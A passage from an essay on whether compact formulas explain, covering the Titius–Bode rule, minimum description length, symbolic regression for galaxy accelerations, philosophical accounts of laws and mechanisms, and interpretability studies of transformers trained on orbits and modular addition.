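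*Evolution of Mean Orbital Spacing in Planetary and Satellite Systems* (2026) rejects astronomer Myron Lecar's 1973 argument that random distances would produce a similar relation if no two neighbours could be too close together. It cites analyses by Pletser, published between 1987 and 2017, which found more structure in the distances of planets and moons than random distributions can account for. The dispute is still open, but it is now about roughly geometric spacing in general, and hardly any of this evidence bears on Titius's own formula.

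### Regular spacing and its possible causes

The formula 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ is almost certainly spurious. The doubling and the special case for Mercury have no support outside the Solar System, and Neptune does not fit the formula. Roughly geometric spacing is a much better candidate for a real regularity, since it appears in many systems and there is a simple physical reason to expect it. The two are easy to confuse because a formula that doubles the distance will fit any roughly geometric system whose ratio is near 2.

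A chance test can't tell us what causes the spacing. If real systems fit the rule better than systems generated by a chance model, the test rules out that model but no other explanation. Bovaird and Lineweaver review several simulations that produce roughly geometric spacing in different ways. In one, planets grow from seeds in a disk of gas and dust until the dust runs out. In another, the planets' gravitational pull on one another makes some ratios of their orbital periods less stable than others. In a third, by the astronomer Jacques Laskar, 100,000 small bodies merge whenever they come close, until no more close encounters are possible.

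Testing what causes the spacing requires predictions on which the explanations differ. Krommydas and Scardigli explain that Laskar's model makes such a prediction, because the spacing it produces depends on how the original material was distributed. The planets' distances form a geometric series if the density was inversely proportional to the 3/2 power of distance, whereas the square roots of their distances are evenly spaced if the density was uniform.

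Huang and Bakos also examined the ratios between neighbouring periods. If all the hypothetical planets existed, unusually many neighbouring pairs would have period ratios close to 3:2. The known planets in systems that needed no insertions show no such excess, which suggests that the rule predicts planets in gaps that are actually empty.

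## What theories of compression and explanation can and cannot show

The chance tests of the Titius–Bode rule had to guess a fair penalty for its constants and exceptions. The principle of minimum description length prices them in the same unit as the errors. It prefers the rule with the smallest total of

bits to state the rule + bits to state its errors

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so picking one of N equally likely options takes log₂ N bits. A rule compresses the data if stating the rule and the data's deviations from it takes fewer bits in total than listing the measurements.

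### Counting the bits

To compare the three formulas, we need a price for everything that goes into them. These prices are rough but reasonable:

- **Wavelengths.** Ångström's figures are good to about 0.1 Å. There are 30,000 steps of that size between 4000 and 7000 Å, so each wavelength costs 15 bits.
- **Distances.** Kepler's distances are good to roughly 0.1%. There are about 5,500 steps of that size between 0.2 and 50 AU, so each distance costs 12.4 bits. The Earth's is free because it defines the unit.
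- **Formulas.** Each symbol costs 3 bits, enough to choose among eight kinds (a variable, a number, +, −, ×, ÷, a power and a square). Each single digit costs another 3 bits, and Balmer's 3645.6 costs as much as a wavelength.
- **Hidden choices.** Choosing one of N alternatives costs log₂ N bits.
- **Errors.** If the worst miss is K steps, each error is a whole number between −K and K, which costs log₂(2K + 1) bits.

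The largest error is 1 step for Balmer's formula, 5 for Kepler's law (Mercury) and 50 for the Titius–Bode law (Mars). Kepler's law here uses each planet's orbital period to predict its distance from the Sun.

| Formula | Listing the data | Symbols | Constants | Hidden choices | Errors | Total with the rule | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balmer, 4 lines | 60 | 27 | 18 | 5 | 6 | 56 | 4 |
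| Kepler, 5 planets | 62 | 15 | 6 | 8 | 17 | 46 | 16 |
| Titius–Bode, 5 planets | 62 | 21 | 9 | 8 | 33 | 71 | −9 |

The full description of each formula includes the hidden choices made in fitting it, and these add to its length. For Balmer's formula, they are the starting value of m and the preference for Ångström's figures. For Kepler's law, they are the use of the mean distance and the selection of one relation from the many he might have tried. For Titius–Bode, they are the exception made for Mercury, the empty place in the sequence and the choice of unit.

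Kepler's law compresses its data well, Balmer's formula barely does, and the Titius–Bode rule takes more bits than a plain list. If the numbers were random, a code fixed in advance would save 16 bits at most once in 65,000 tries, but it could save 4 bits as often as once in 16. However, nobody fixed in advance how many bits each symbol takes, and the results depend heavily on that choice. If symbols took no bits, Balmer's formula and Kepler's law would each save 31 bits and the Titius–Bode rule would save 12. The comparison also favours Kepler's law in one respect, because it needs the periods as input, while the Titius–Bode rule needs only the order of the planets.

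As new cases are added, the result depends less on how many bits we assign to the rule, because the rule is stated only once. Vogel's measurement of the fifth hydrogen line, to the nearest ångström, takes about 12 bits in a list but less than 2 as an error in Balmer's formula. That one line more than triples the formula's saving. The Titius–Bode rule saves about 6 bits each on Uranus and Ceres, and Ceres also fills the rule's empty place, so by 1801 the rule saved about 5 bits overall compared with a list. Neptune then has to be listed in full and marked as an exception, which reduces the saving to about 2 bits. That is close to even odds, which Conway and Zelenka also found by a different method.

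More precise measurements increase a formula's saving only if its errors shrink too. If we state the distances ten times more finely, each one takes 3.3 more bits to list. The Titius–Bode errors also take 3.3 more bits each, so the rule's saving stays the same. With modern distances, Kepler's law is off by at most 3 of the finer steps, and its saving rises from 16 bits to about 35.

### A search through 22 million formulas

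With only four or five numbers to compress, the result is bound to depend on how many bits we assign to each part of the description. Astronomers have applied the same principle to thousands of measurements of galaxies, using a computer to try every formula up to a certain length.

Stars and gas in the outer parts of galaxies move faster than the gravity of the visible matter can account for. Most astronomers attribute the difference to unseen dark matter. A rival theory, Modified Newtonian Dynamics (MOND), which Mordehai Milgrom proposed in 1983, instead changes the laws of motion or gravity at very small accelerations. At each point in a galaxy, astronomers can compare the acceleration that the visible matter should produce, g_bar, with the acceleration they infer from the orbital speed, g_obs. The relation between the two, called the radial acceleration relation, is remarkably tight.

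MOND requires g_obs = g_bar at large accelerations and g_obs = √(g₀ × g_bar) at small ones, where g₀ is a new constant of about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared. It doesn't specify the formula that joins these limits. According to the review *Modified Newtonian Dynamics (MOND)* (2025), the formula has no clear derivation from first principles, so researchers infer it from data. In October 2026, *Cusps, cores, and one acceleration* (2026) noted that the theory still leaves the formula open, and *Dark Matter and MOND successes and degeneracies in reproducing SPARC rotation curves* (2026) called the formula ad hoc.

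In *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression* (2022), Deaglan Bartlett, Harry Desmond and Pedro Ferreira presented a method that builds every formula up to a maximum length from a fixed set of operations, fits the constants in each, and ranks the formulas by description length. Ordinary symbolic regression alters formulas partly at random and can miss a good one. Desmond's *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length* (2025) describes a simple test in which the exhaustive method recovered the bell curve that had generated the data. Four of five leading programs missed the curve, and the fifth found it only in a needlessly long form.

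The method's prices follow the same logic as the rough ones above:

- The errors cost −log of the probability that the formula gives to the data.
- A formula with k symbols of n different kinds costs k log n.
- A constant costs more the more precisely one states it. Rounding it saves bits but makes the errors larger, so the method uses the precision that gives the lowest total.

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is 1.44 bits.

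Desmond, Bartlett and Ferreira (2023), in *On the functional form of the radial acceleration relation*, applied the method to 2,696 measurements from 147 galaxies and tried all 22 million formulas with up to nine symbols. The raw data cost 53,471 nats. The best formula brought this down to −1,250.6. (The cost of errors in continuous measurements depends on the choice of unit and can be negative, so only differences between formulas matter.) In units of 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared, it reads

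g_obs = 0.84 × (|g_bar − 0.02|^0.38 + g_bar)

The formula has nine symbols of five kinds, so describing its structure takes 9 × ln 5, or 14.5 nats. A standard MOND formula scored 58 nats worse, which makes it about 10²⁵ times less probable by this measure.

Desmond and colleagues also ran the search on simulated galaxies whose accelerations they generated from MOND formulas, with the same number of measurements and the same uncertainties as the real data. This comparison helps in judging the result from the real galaxies, which looks like strong evidence against MOND.

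| Data | Formula | Errors | Symbols | Constants | Total (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real galaxies | best found | −1279.1 | 14.5 | 14.0 | −1250.6 |
| Real galaxies | standard MOND formula | −1212.8 | 16.1 | 3.9 | −1192.7 |
| Simulated from the standard formula | best found | −2045.2 | 12.9 | 4.9 | −2027.4 |
| Simulated from the standard formula | the true one | −2041.1 | 16.1 | 3.9 | −2021.1 |
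| Simulated with neighbouring galaxies | best found | −2017.7 | 14.5 | 3.1 | −2000.0 |
| Simulated with neighbouring galaxies | the true one | −2016.0 | 139.9 | 5.9 | −1870.2 |

In the first simulation, fifteen formulas compressed the data better than the formula that had generated it. The best of them gives g_obs = 0.63 × g_bar at very large accelerations, where the true formula gives g_obs = g_bar. Its predictions there, outside the range of the data, would be more than a third too low.

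The second simulation included an effect that MOND predicts, in which the gravity of neighbouring galaxies changes the motions inside a galaxy. The true formula now needs 59 symbols. It fits the data almost as well as the best nine-symbol formula, but it scores 130 nats worse because it is so long. On these data the standard MOND formula scores 53 nats worse than the top formula, close to the 58-nat gap on real galaxies. So we should expect a gap of about that size even if MOND is right.

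Desmond and colleagues concluded that the data could neither establish nor rule out MOND. More measurements of the same kind would not settle the question, because some of the false formulas fit slightly better than the true one within the measured range. Astronomers would need to measure smaller and larger accelerations. The analysis treats all measurements as independent, although those from one galaxy share some errors. The six top formulas for the real data also have a sudden kink, probably because nine symbols are too few for a smooth bend.

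A formula that already has a derivation can also lose to a shorter one. Desmond reports that, on 32 measurements of how fast the universe expanded at different times, a shorter formula beat the Friedmann equation, which follows from general relativity, by 7 nats. He doesn't take this as evidence against the equation, because the two formulas are nearly identical over the range of the data and, with so few measurements, the shorter one scores better.

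He also shows that the result of a search depends heavily on which formulas count as short. When he searched for the energy field that might have driven the universe's earliest expansion, the default measure of length favoured exp(−exp(exp(exp(φ)))), where φ is the strength of the field. He considered this unlikely to come from any sensible theory. He then changed the measure so that combinations of operations common in published theories counted as shorter, and the search returned more conventional formulas. Researchers who use minimum description length have to state such preferences explicitly, but they still have to choose them.

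### Compression as understanding

Some philosophers think that compression is much of what we want from science. The physicist Ernst Mach argued in *The Science of Mechanics* (1883) that the purpose of science is economy of thought, which saves us from experiencing or remembering every fact separately. His example was refraction, the bending of light passing from air into glass. He thought that nature contains only individual cases of bending, and that the law of refraction is a concise rule for reconstructing them. On this view, Balmer's formula did for hydrogen what a law is supposed to do, and anyone who asks why it holds is asking for a more economical rule that covers more facts.

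David Lewis used a similar idea from 1973 onwards to say what a law of nature is. He considered all the true descriptions of the world's entire history, organised into systems of axioms and their consequences. A system's strength is how much of that history it describes, and greater strength can make a system more complicated. The laws are the regularities that follow from the system with the best balance of simplicity and strength. Lewis didn't think anything further had to make these regularities hold.

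Lewis's account closely resembles minimum description length, except that his best system has to cover everything that ever happens. The galaxy simulations show that a limited set of data can favour the wrong formula, which is consistent with his account. On that account, Balmer's formula is lawful because it follows from quantum mechanics, which describes a vast range of facts very concisely, although nobody could have known this in 1885. The Titius–Bode rule barely shortens the description of even our own planets' distances, so there is little reason to include it in the system.

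Lewis also faced the problem that a theory's simplicity depends on the language it is written in. Anyone can make a complicated theory look simple by inventing a single word for everything it says. Lewis answered in 1983 that the axioms must refer to natural properties, such as mass and charge, which mark real similarities between things. Critics reply that this assumes we know which properties are natural before we know the laws.

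Daniel Wilkenfeld's *Understanding as Compression* extends the idea from laws to people. He argues that one person understands something better than another if they can generate more useful information about it from a smaller accurate representation. One of his examples is a fellow student who memorised a long proof in logic word for word and would have been stuck if he had forgotten even a trivial step. An experienced logician remembers a few main ideas and some general methods and can rebuild the rest. Wilkenfeld thinks understanding consists in this ability.

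The compression view gives a sensible ranking of how well people understand the hydrogen spectrum. Someone who knows Balmer's formula understands it better than someone who has memorised four wavelengths. Someone who knows Bohr's theory understands it better still, because the same few assumptions also give the size of the atom, the lines of ionised helium and the companion lines of deuterium. A supporter of this view can therefore agree that Balmer's formula left something out and say that it needed more compression.

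Wilkenfeld considers an awkward case for his account, in which 22 data points come from a quadratic curve plus random errors. A curve with ten powers of x fits the points more closely, and it takes less memory than the quadratic together with all 22 errors. He accepts that the wrong curve gives more understanding of those points alone, but says the quadratic is better for understanding the wider world because it predicts future data. This seems right, but it means we can't judge understanding from the data in hand. The galaxy formulas are a harder case, because new measurements in the same range would not show which ones are wrong.

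Other versions of the idea are more modest. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in calling a pattern real if a description of it compresses the data and predicts clearly better than chance. He uses this to define a basic kind of understanding that a machine could have, but says it may not be enough for explaining causes and mechanisms. In *Compressing Graphs* (2023), understanding depends on both compression and how the pieces of knowledge are connected.

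### Causes, interventions and mechanisms

The main objection is that a short, reliable rule can leave out the causes of what it predicts. A falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it. Wesley Salmon argued in the 1980s that to explain an event we have to show how it fits into the world's network of causes. The barometer and the storm both depend on a drop in air pressure, so an explanation of the storm has to mention the pressure.

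In *When mechanistic models explain*, Carl Craver adds that one could predict the sunrise from a rooster's daily rhythm without explaining it. He also cites Balmer's formula, which gives the wavelengths of hydrogen's spectral lines but not why the lines are where they are. His main example is the set of equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 for the electrical pulse that travels along a squid's nerve fibre. The equations drew partly on known laws of physics and worked for many kinds of nerve cell in many species. Hodgkin and Huxley still denied that they had explained the pulse, because they didn't know what in the cell's membrane let the charged particles through. On Craver's account, the explanation came gradually, as later researchers worked out the details.

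Craver answers the objection that Hodgkin and Huxley were too modest with a practical point from the philosopher James Woodward. An explanation lets us work out what would happen if things were different, and a deeper explanation covers more such changes. It also shows when a rule will stop working, which helps anyone who wants to control the system.

Woodward's own test is whether a relation is invariant under intervention, meaning that it still holds when someone deliberately changes one of its quantities. The test does not require a mechanism. The relation between a barometer and the weather fails it, as the cyclist's heart-rate formula did. A relation can be explanatory even if it holds only over a limited range of changes, and a wider range makes the explanation deeper.

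David Kaplan and Craver set a stricter standard in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (2011). They hold that a mathematical model explains a phenomenon, rather than redescribing it, only if its elements plausibly correspond to elements of the mechanism. Craver gives the example of a slide rule, two sticks marked with logarithmic scales, which multiplies correctly but which nobody would take as an account of how people multiply. Neural networks raise the same difficulty because different algorithms can produce the same outputs.

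Bohr's atom does well but not perfectly by this standard. The nuclear charge, the masses and the energy levels in his formula correspond to real features of hydrogen, but the electron's circular path doesn't. Kepler's account of the Sun's push does badly because the planets don't have the volumes and quantities of matter that it requires.

An explanation can identify a mechanism without explaining every part of it. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that mechanisms usually contain further mechanisms, and that no single level is the only one that counts. For example, a nerve cell's firing can be a simple step in an explanation of behaviour and the thing to explain in a study of the cell's membrane. Newton had therefore found a mechanism for the orbits when he derived Kepler's law from gravity, even though he had no account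 of how gravity acts across empty space.

Albert Einstein's later theory of gravity did not make that explanation worthless, and some explanations depend on leaving detail out. The philosopher Robert Batterman's main examples come from substances near a critical temperature, above which liquid and vapour are no longer distinct. As a fluid approaches this temperature from below, the difference in density between its liquid and vapour shrinks, following nearly the same power law in fluids as different as neon and methane. A full account of the molecules in neon would not explain why methane behaves the same way. Physicists explain the similarity by showing mathematically that most molecular details make no difference near the critical point.

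Ross (2014), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, argues against Kaplan and Craver that at least one mathematical model in neuroscience explains in the way Batterman describes without meeting their requirement.

This is a good reply to the view that more mechanical detail always makes a better explanation. But it doesn't make Balmer's formula an explanation, because the formula leaves out the mechanism without showing that its details don't matter. Newton's derivation does show this for one detail, the planet's mass, which cancels. That explains why a light planet obeys nearly the same law as a heavy one.

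Graner and Dubrulle's symmetry argument about the Titius–Bode rule is even closer to Batterman's examples, because it doesn't depend on which forces act in the disk. If planets form in disks with the symmetries it assumes, the argument would explain why roughly geometric spacing is common, but not the specific numbers in Titius's rule.

Kamözüt (2009), in *Doğa Yasaları ile Rastlantısal Genellemeler Ayrımı*, distinguishes laws of nature from accidental generalisations by how a formula relates to the rest of science. The ideal gas law, which links a gas's pressure, volume and temperature, fails at high pressure. The theory behind it treats molecules as points that don't collide with one another, so it predicts these failures, and they count in its favour. The Titius–Bode rule has no such theory behind it, so its failures count only against it.

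The argument is sound, although Kamözüt overstates the puzzle. Kepler's third law predicts a planet's distance only when we supply its period, and then it is accurate to within 0.5%. Kamözüt nevertheless lists errors of more than 30% for Kepler and claims that the Titius–Bode rule fits the planets far better than Kepler's laws.

### What the formulas say about changes

Asking Woodward's what-if questions is a more direct test of a formula than asking whether it feels like an explanation. Kepler's law answers one such question, and engineers can check the answer. A satellite 7,000 km from the centre of the Earth takes 97 minutes to complete an orbit. If its engines move it to 14,000 km, the law predicts that its period will grow by a factor of 2^(3/2), or 2.83, to about 4.6 hours. Moving the satellite is a real intervention, and someone who knows nothing about gravity can use the law to predict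 the result correctly.

If the Sun had twice its mass and the Earth orbited at the same distance as today, Newton's T² = (4π²/GM) × a³ gives a year of 258 days, which is 1/√2, or 0.71, of its present length. Kepler's T² = a³ doesn't include the Sun's mass, so it doesn't show how the year would change. Anyone who applied it anyway would conclude that the year stays the same.

The words "at the same distance" are essential. If the Sun's mass doubled overnight, the Earth would be moving too slowly to stay in its circular orbit. It would fall into an elongated orbit with a mean distance of 0.67 AU and a year of 141 days. We can use Newton's theory to calculate the length of the year in both cases, and to see that the two cases are different.

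Balmer's formula does worse than Kepler's law on this test. It relates wavelengths to the number m, but Balmer did not know what m was, so he could not have said how to change it. Bohr's theory identifies m with an energy level and also predicts what happens if we change the parts of the atom. Physicists have replaced hydrogen's electron with a muon, a particle with the same charge and 207 times the mass. With a correction for the motion of the nucleus, the theory predicts that every wavelength becomes about 186 times shorter, which moves Balmer's red line to about 35 Å, in the soft X-ray range.

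The Titius–Bode rule provides no answers to these questions. Its only variable is n, the planet's place in the sequence, which nobody can change without changing something else. If something moved Jupiter from 5.2 to 6 AU, the rule wouldn't predict whether Jupiter would stay there, how long its year would be, or whether Saturn would move too. If Mars disappeared, the rule wouldn't even determine whether Jupiter would keep the same n.

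| Change | The formula alone | With an accepted theory |
|---|---|---|
| Move a satellite to twice the distance | Kepler: period 2.83 times as long | the same |
| Double the Sun's mass at a fixed distance | Kepler: no answer | year 0.71 times as long |
| Replace hydrogen's electron with a muon | Balmer: no answer | wavelengths about 186 times shorter |
| Move Jupiter to 6 AU | Titius–Bode: no answer | year of 14.7 years |

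The last answer comes from Kepler's law and Newton's theory, since the Titius–Bode rule has no accepted theory of its own.

Bit counts do not show whether a formula predicts what happens when someone changes one of its quantities. Kepler's law and Balmer's formula both compress their data, and with more lines Balmer's formula does so extremely well, but only Kepler's law makes such predictions. The difference is that Kepler's law refers to distance, which we can alter, while Balmer's m only numbered the lines until Bohr gave it a physical meaning.

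### How far intervention and mechanism come apart

Kepler's law shows that a formula can be reliable under intervention when nobody knows the mechanism. Kepler had the wrong physics in 1619, but his law would have given the right period for a satellite moved to a new orbit, once the Earth's constant had been measured from a single satellite. That is most of what an explanation could offer someone who only wants to move satellites.

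A proposed mechanism can correctly predict the results of interventions and still be wrong. Bohr's model gives the correct wavelengths when physicists replace the nucleus or the electron, but electrons don't travel in the circular orbits it describes.

Knowing the mechanism doesn't always let us predict the result of a change, either. Newton's theory gives the forces between the planets very accurately, but small differences in the planets' positions grow so quickly that astronomers can't calculate where the Earth will be in its orbit 100 million years from now. If someone moved Mercury by a metre today, astronomers could calculate the immediate change in the forces, but not where the planets would eventually end up.

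Knowing the mechanism behind a formula lets us predict which interventions will leave the formula valid. We couldn't tell from Kepler's third law alone that it will fail if the central body gains mass, or if the orbiting body is nearly as heavy as the central one. Without a mechanism, we can learn these limits only by seeing the law fail. An engineer who had tested the law on a thousand Earth satellites could trust it for the next one, but would have no good reason to use the same constant around Mars.

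## Experiments on networks trained on data from a known rule

A neural network trained on orbits may predict the next orbit very well and still be useless for anything else. Researchers can test this by generating the training data from a rule they chose, because they can then make as many new cases as they like and know the right answer to each. They can also retrain the network from different random weights.

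Knowing the rule behind the data doesn't reveal what the network does, so researchers have to check any short description against the network as well as the rule.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that had learned to predict planetary positions, as Kepler could, would also learn Newton's laws. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions at regular intervals. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to predict each position from the earlier ones. It had 109 million parameters (adjustable weights) and trained on 20 billion tokens, the units a transformer reads. Most tokens were coordinates, each rounded to one of 7,000 values.

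On solar systems that were not in the training data, the transformer's predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Planets move so little between observations that predicting no movement at all would score about 0.998, but the transformer's mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from that method.

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network, training it a little further to predict the gravitational force on a planet. They ran symbolic regression on 1,000 of its force predictions at a time, for five different samples of solar systems. The correct formula is m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them.

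| Sample | Formula found for the force (up to a constant factor) |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

None of these formulas contains all three quantities, and three of them leave out the distance. To check that symbolic regression could find the correct law, Vafa and colleagues built a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities. It predicted the force from the two most similar cases in its training data. Symbolic regression on its predictions returned Newton's law for all five samples.

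The five formulas are better evidence that the transformer's predictions of gravitational force follow no simple law than that they follow any of these. All five samples came from the same fine-tuned network, so if it had learned a real law, that law should not have changed with the sample. Symbolic regression returns the best short formula it can find, even when no short formula fits well. The second and fifth formulas describe a force that barely varies, because the cosine of a cosine always lies between 0.54 and 1, and the third also describes a force that barely varies.

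The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the transformer. A planet's mass cancels out of Newton's derivation, so nobody can work out the mass of a light planet from its orbit. The comparison model, however, received the mass as an input. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two correct force values from every test orbit in the fine-tuning data, so the transformer only had to account for the distance. In a test on our solar system, they removed the mass by rescaling the forces so that the largest on each planet was 1, and the predictions were still poor. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses and got the formula m₁/e^r. Missing information about mass therefore explains at most part of the failure.

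In a broader test that didn't involve force, Vafa and colleagues made up 100 small tasks whose answers depended only on the planets' true state, and fine-tuned the network separately on each. The network often gave different answers for similar states and similar answers for very different ones. If it had organised its knowledge around the true state, it should have given similar answers for similar states.

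They found a similar result with networks trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. These networks almost always predicted a legal next move. When one of them was fine-tuned to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the right one. The network had kept just enough information about the board to predict the next move.

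### Ellipses or forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to the 7,000 tokens. At the start of training, the tokens for two neighbouring coordinates are no more alike than any other two, so the network has to learn from examples which places are close together. They tested Vafa's trained network with a linear probe, a linear fit used to check whether a quantity can be read off a network's internal activity, and recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86. A circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud, and a network that can't locate a planet accurately is unlikely to compute its distance from the star.

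They therefore trained transformers that took coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added small random errors to the inputs during training so that the networks learned to recover from their own mistakes. Their data were simpler than Vafa's, with one planet orbiting a star of fixed mass. They mainly varied the context length, the number of past positions a network could use.

Two positions are enough if the network computes the force. Suppose a planet of unit mass circles at distance 1, in units where the force on it is 1/r², and its position is recorded every 0.2 units of time. The last two recorded positions are (0.9801, −0.1987) and (1, 0).

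1. With no force, the planet would repeat its last step and reach (1.0199, 0.1987).
2. The star pulls it inwards with a force of 1, which changes the position by 1 × 0.2², or 0.04, over one step. That puts it at (0.9799, 0.1987).
3. The true next position is (0.9801, 0.1987).

With 100 positions, the network can instead fit an ellipse to all of them and continue along the curve, without computing any forces. Liu and colleagues used linear probes to look for the quantities that each method would need.

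| Context length | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse's size and orientation | Prediction over many steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | worse |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | better |

They call the first network Newtonian and the second Keplerian. The Keplerian one predicts better, which they attribute to its greater resistance to noise. This makes sense because step 1 above turns independent errors in the two positions into an error about 2.2 times as large in the next position, whereas a curve through 100 points averages out many of the errors. Choosing between these networks by accuracy alone would therefore favor the Keplerian one, even though the force is harder to read from it.

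The Newtonian network captures less about gravity than its name suggests. Because the star's mass never changed, the force depended only on distance, and the probe had to match a single curve, 1/r². Two positions give a planet's velocity but not its acceleration, so this network could not detect that a new star was heavier. It would make the same error as someone who used the Sun's constant in Kepler's law for the moons of Jupiter.

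### What a linear probe leaves open

A successful linear probe shows that a network contains information about a quantity at some point, but not that the later layers use it. The force depends only on the planet's current position, which the network receives as an input. The network's units pass sums of the coordinates through fixed curves, and with enough units some weighted sum of the results could come close to 1/r² as a by-product. Running the same probe on an untrained network would show how much of the R² arises this way.

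Liu and colleagues also reported the best score from any layer, a hidden choice that raises every score. They did this for both context lengths, so it can't easily explain why the force is more readable in one network and the ellipse in the other. That contrast is better evidence than any single R², but it is only a correlation.

An intervention would directly test whether the network uses the quantity that the probe found. If the two-position network works by the steps above, changing its internal activity to represent an extra 0.1 of force should move the next predicted position by 0.1 × 0.2², or 0.004, in the direction of that force. If the prediction did not change, the network would not be using that quantity. Liu and colleagues relied on probes, and they acknowledge that a probe can find only what someone already thought to look for. Vafa and colleagues add that when probes can read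 several descriptions of the planets' state from the same activity, they can't determine which one the network uses.

### Addition on a circle

Researchers have made such interventions in much smaller networks trained on arithmetic. The best-studied task is modular addition, in which the count returns to zero after reaching a fixed number, as on a clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers from 0 to 112 in this way, so that 70 + 60 gives 17 instead of 130. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It first memorised those pairs and failed on the rest. Long afterwards, with no new data, it began to get nearly all the others right. Researchers call this delayed jump in accuracy grokking.

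For each pair a and b, the network gives every possible answer c a score, and the highest score wins. Nanda and colleagues found that the scores closely follow

score(c) = Σ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where the sum runs over just five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and each αₖ is a fitted constant. Each k, which they call a frequency, is a different way of arranging the 113 numbers round a circle. Here is how the network would add 70 and 60 with k = 14.

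1. Each number n sits 14n/113 of a turn round the circle. That puts 70 at 242.1° and 60 at 156.1°.
2. The network has the cosine and sine of each angle, and it combines them with the rule cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. This gives (−0.468)(−0.914) − (−0.884)(0.405) = 0.786. The matching rule for sines gives 0.619. Together these specify an angle of 38.2°.
3. It compares this with the angle of every possible answer. The number 17 also sits at 38.2°, so its cosine is 1, the highest possible.

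One frequency isn't enough in practice. With k = 14, the number 25 sits at 35.0°, so it scores 0.998, almost the same as 17. But at the other frequencies, 25 sits farther from 17. If all five frequencies count equally, 17 scores 5 in total and 25 scores 1.4.

The formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Nanda and colleagues then tested whether the network depended on these circles. If it did, the units in its last hidden layer should affect the scores only through ten combinations of their activity, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. The table gives the loss, the penalty for wrong or unsure answers that training is meant to reduce. A network that gave every answer the same probability would have a loss of 4.73.

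| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten combinations | 5.27 |
| Remove everything except the ten combinations | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the scores with the formula | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |

Without the ten combinations the network does worse than guessing, and without the rest it does slightly better than before. This is much stronger evidence than a close fit. In the last row, the formula adds better than the network does, so it isn't an exact description of the network. The remaining 5% of the variation is part of what the network computes, even though it doesn't help it add.

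A probe can find structure that a network makes no significant use of. The first layer of the same network arranges the numbers around six circles. A linear probe on that layer would have found all six, though the later layers make significant use of only five.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Step 2 requires the network to multiply a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. Transformers can do this through attention, the part that combines information from different positions in the input. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two transformers to add numbers modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with fixed attention. The second could only add its two inputs together before passing them to the units. Both networks arranged the numbers in circles and added correctly, but they used different methods.

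Zhong and colleagues call the method with multiplication the Clock and the other one the Pizza. The Pizza method uses the midpoint between the two numbers. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint of 3 and 5 lies towards 4, and the midpoint of 9 and 11 lies towards 10. Both pairs add up to 8 on a clock, and their midpoints lie on one line through the centre because 4 and 10 are opposite each other. Every pair that adds up to 8 has its midpoint on this line, while pairs that add up to 9 have theirs on a line half an hour further round. The network only has to find the line nearest the midpoint, which means finding the slice of the pizza that the midpoint is in.

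The midpoint's angle is half the angle of the sum, so the network still has to double it. The network's units replace negative numbers with zero, and two of them can compute an absolute value. Since |cos t| − |sin t| is never more than 0.17 away from cos 2t, the network can double the angle well enough with a few absolute values.

The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. The scores include this weakness as an extra factor:

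score(c) = |cos(πk(a − b)/59)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/59)

The factor is near zero when a and b are nearly opposite on the circle for that k. The Clock formula has only the second part, so it makes different predictions about the network.

| Measurement | Clock predicts | Pizza predicts | Ordinary attention | Fixed attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity between the effects of nudging a and nudging b | not 100% | 100% | 33% | 99% |
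| How little the correct answer's score depends on a − b (0 to 1) | high | low | 0.85 | 0.17 |

The network with ordinary attention behaves like the Clock, and the one with fixed attention behaves like the Pizza. Zhong and colleagues also removed all but one circle from each network's first layer. As the formulas predict, the Pizza network's accuracy dropped to zero for certain differences between a and b, while the Clock network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference. The Pizza network got 33% of all sums right with one circle and 91% with three, because each circle works for differences where the others do poorly.

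The Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the Pizza network's scores, and the Clock formula accounted for about 75%. The two formulas differ only by the extra factor, so even if a network followed the Pizza formula exactly, the Clock formula would account for about 80% of the variation by the same measure. The 75% figure therefore doesn't partially support the Clock.

So Nanda's account held for the kind of network it described, but not for every network that adds correctly. Zhong and colleagues could move networks from one method to the other by gradually strengthening or weakening the attention, but many networks used neither method. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that added perfectly met a strict test for circles, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left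 the methods of these other networks for later study.

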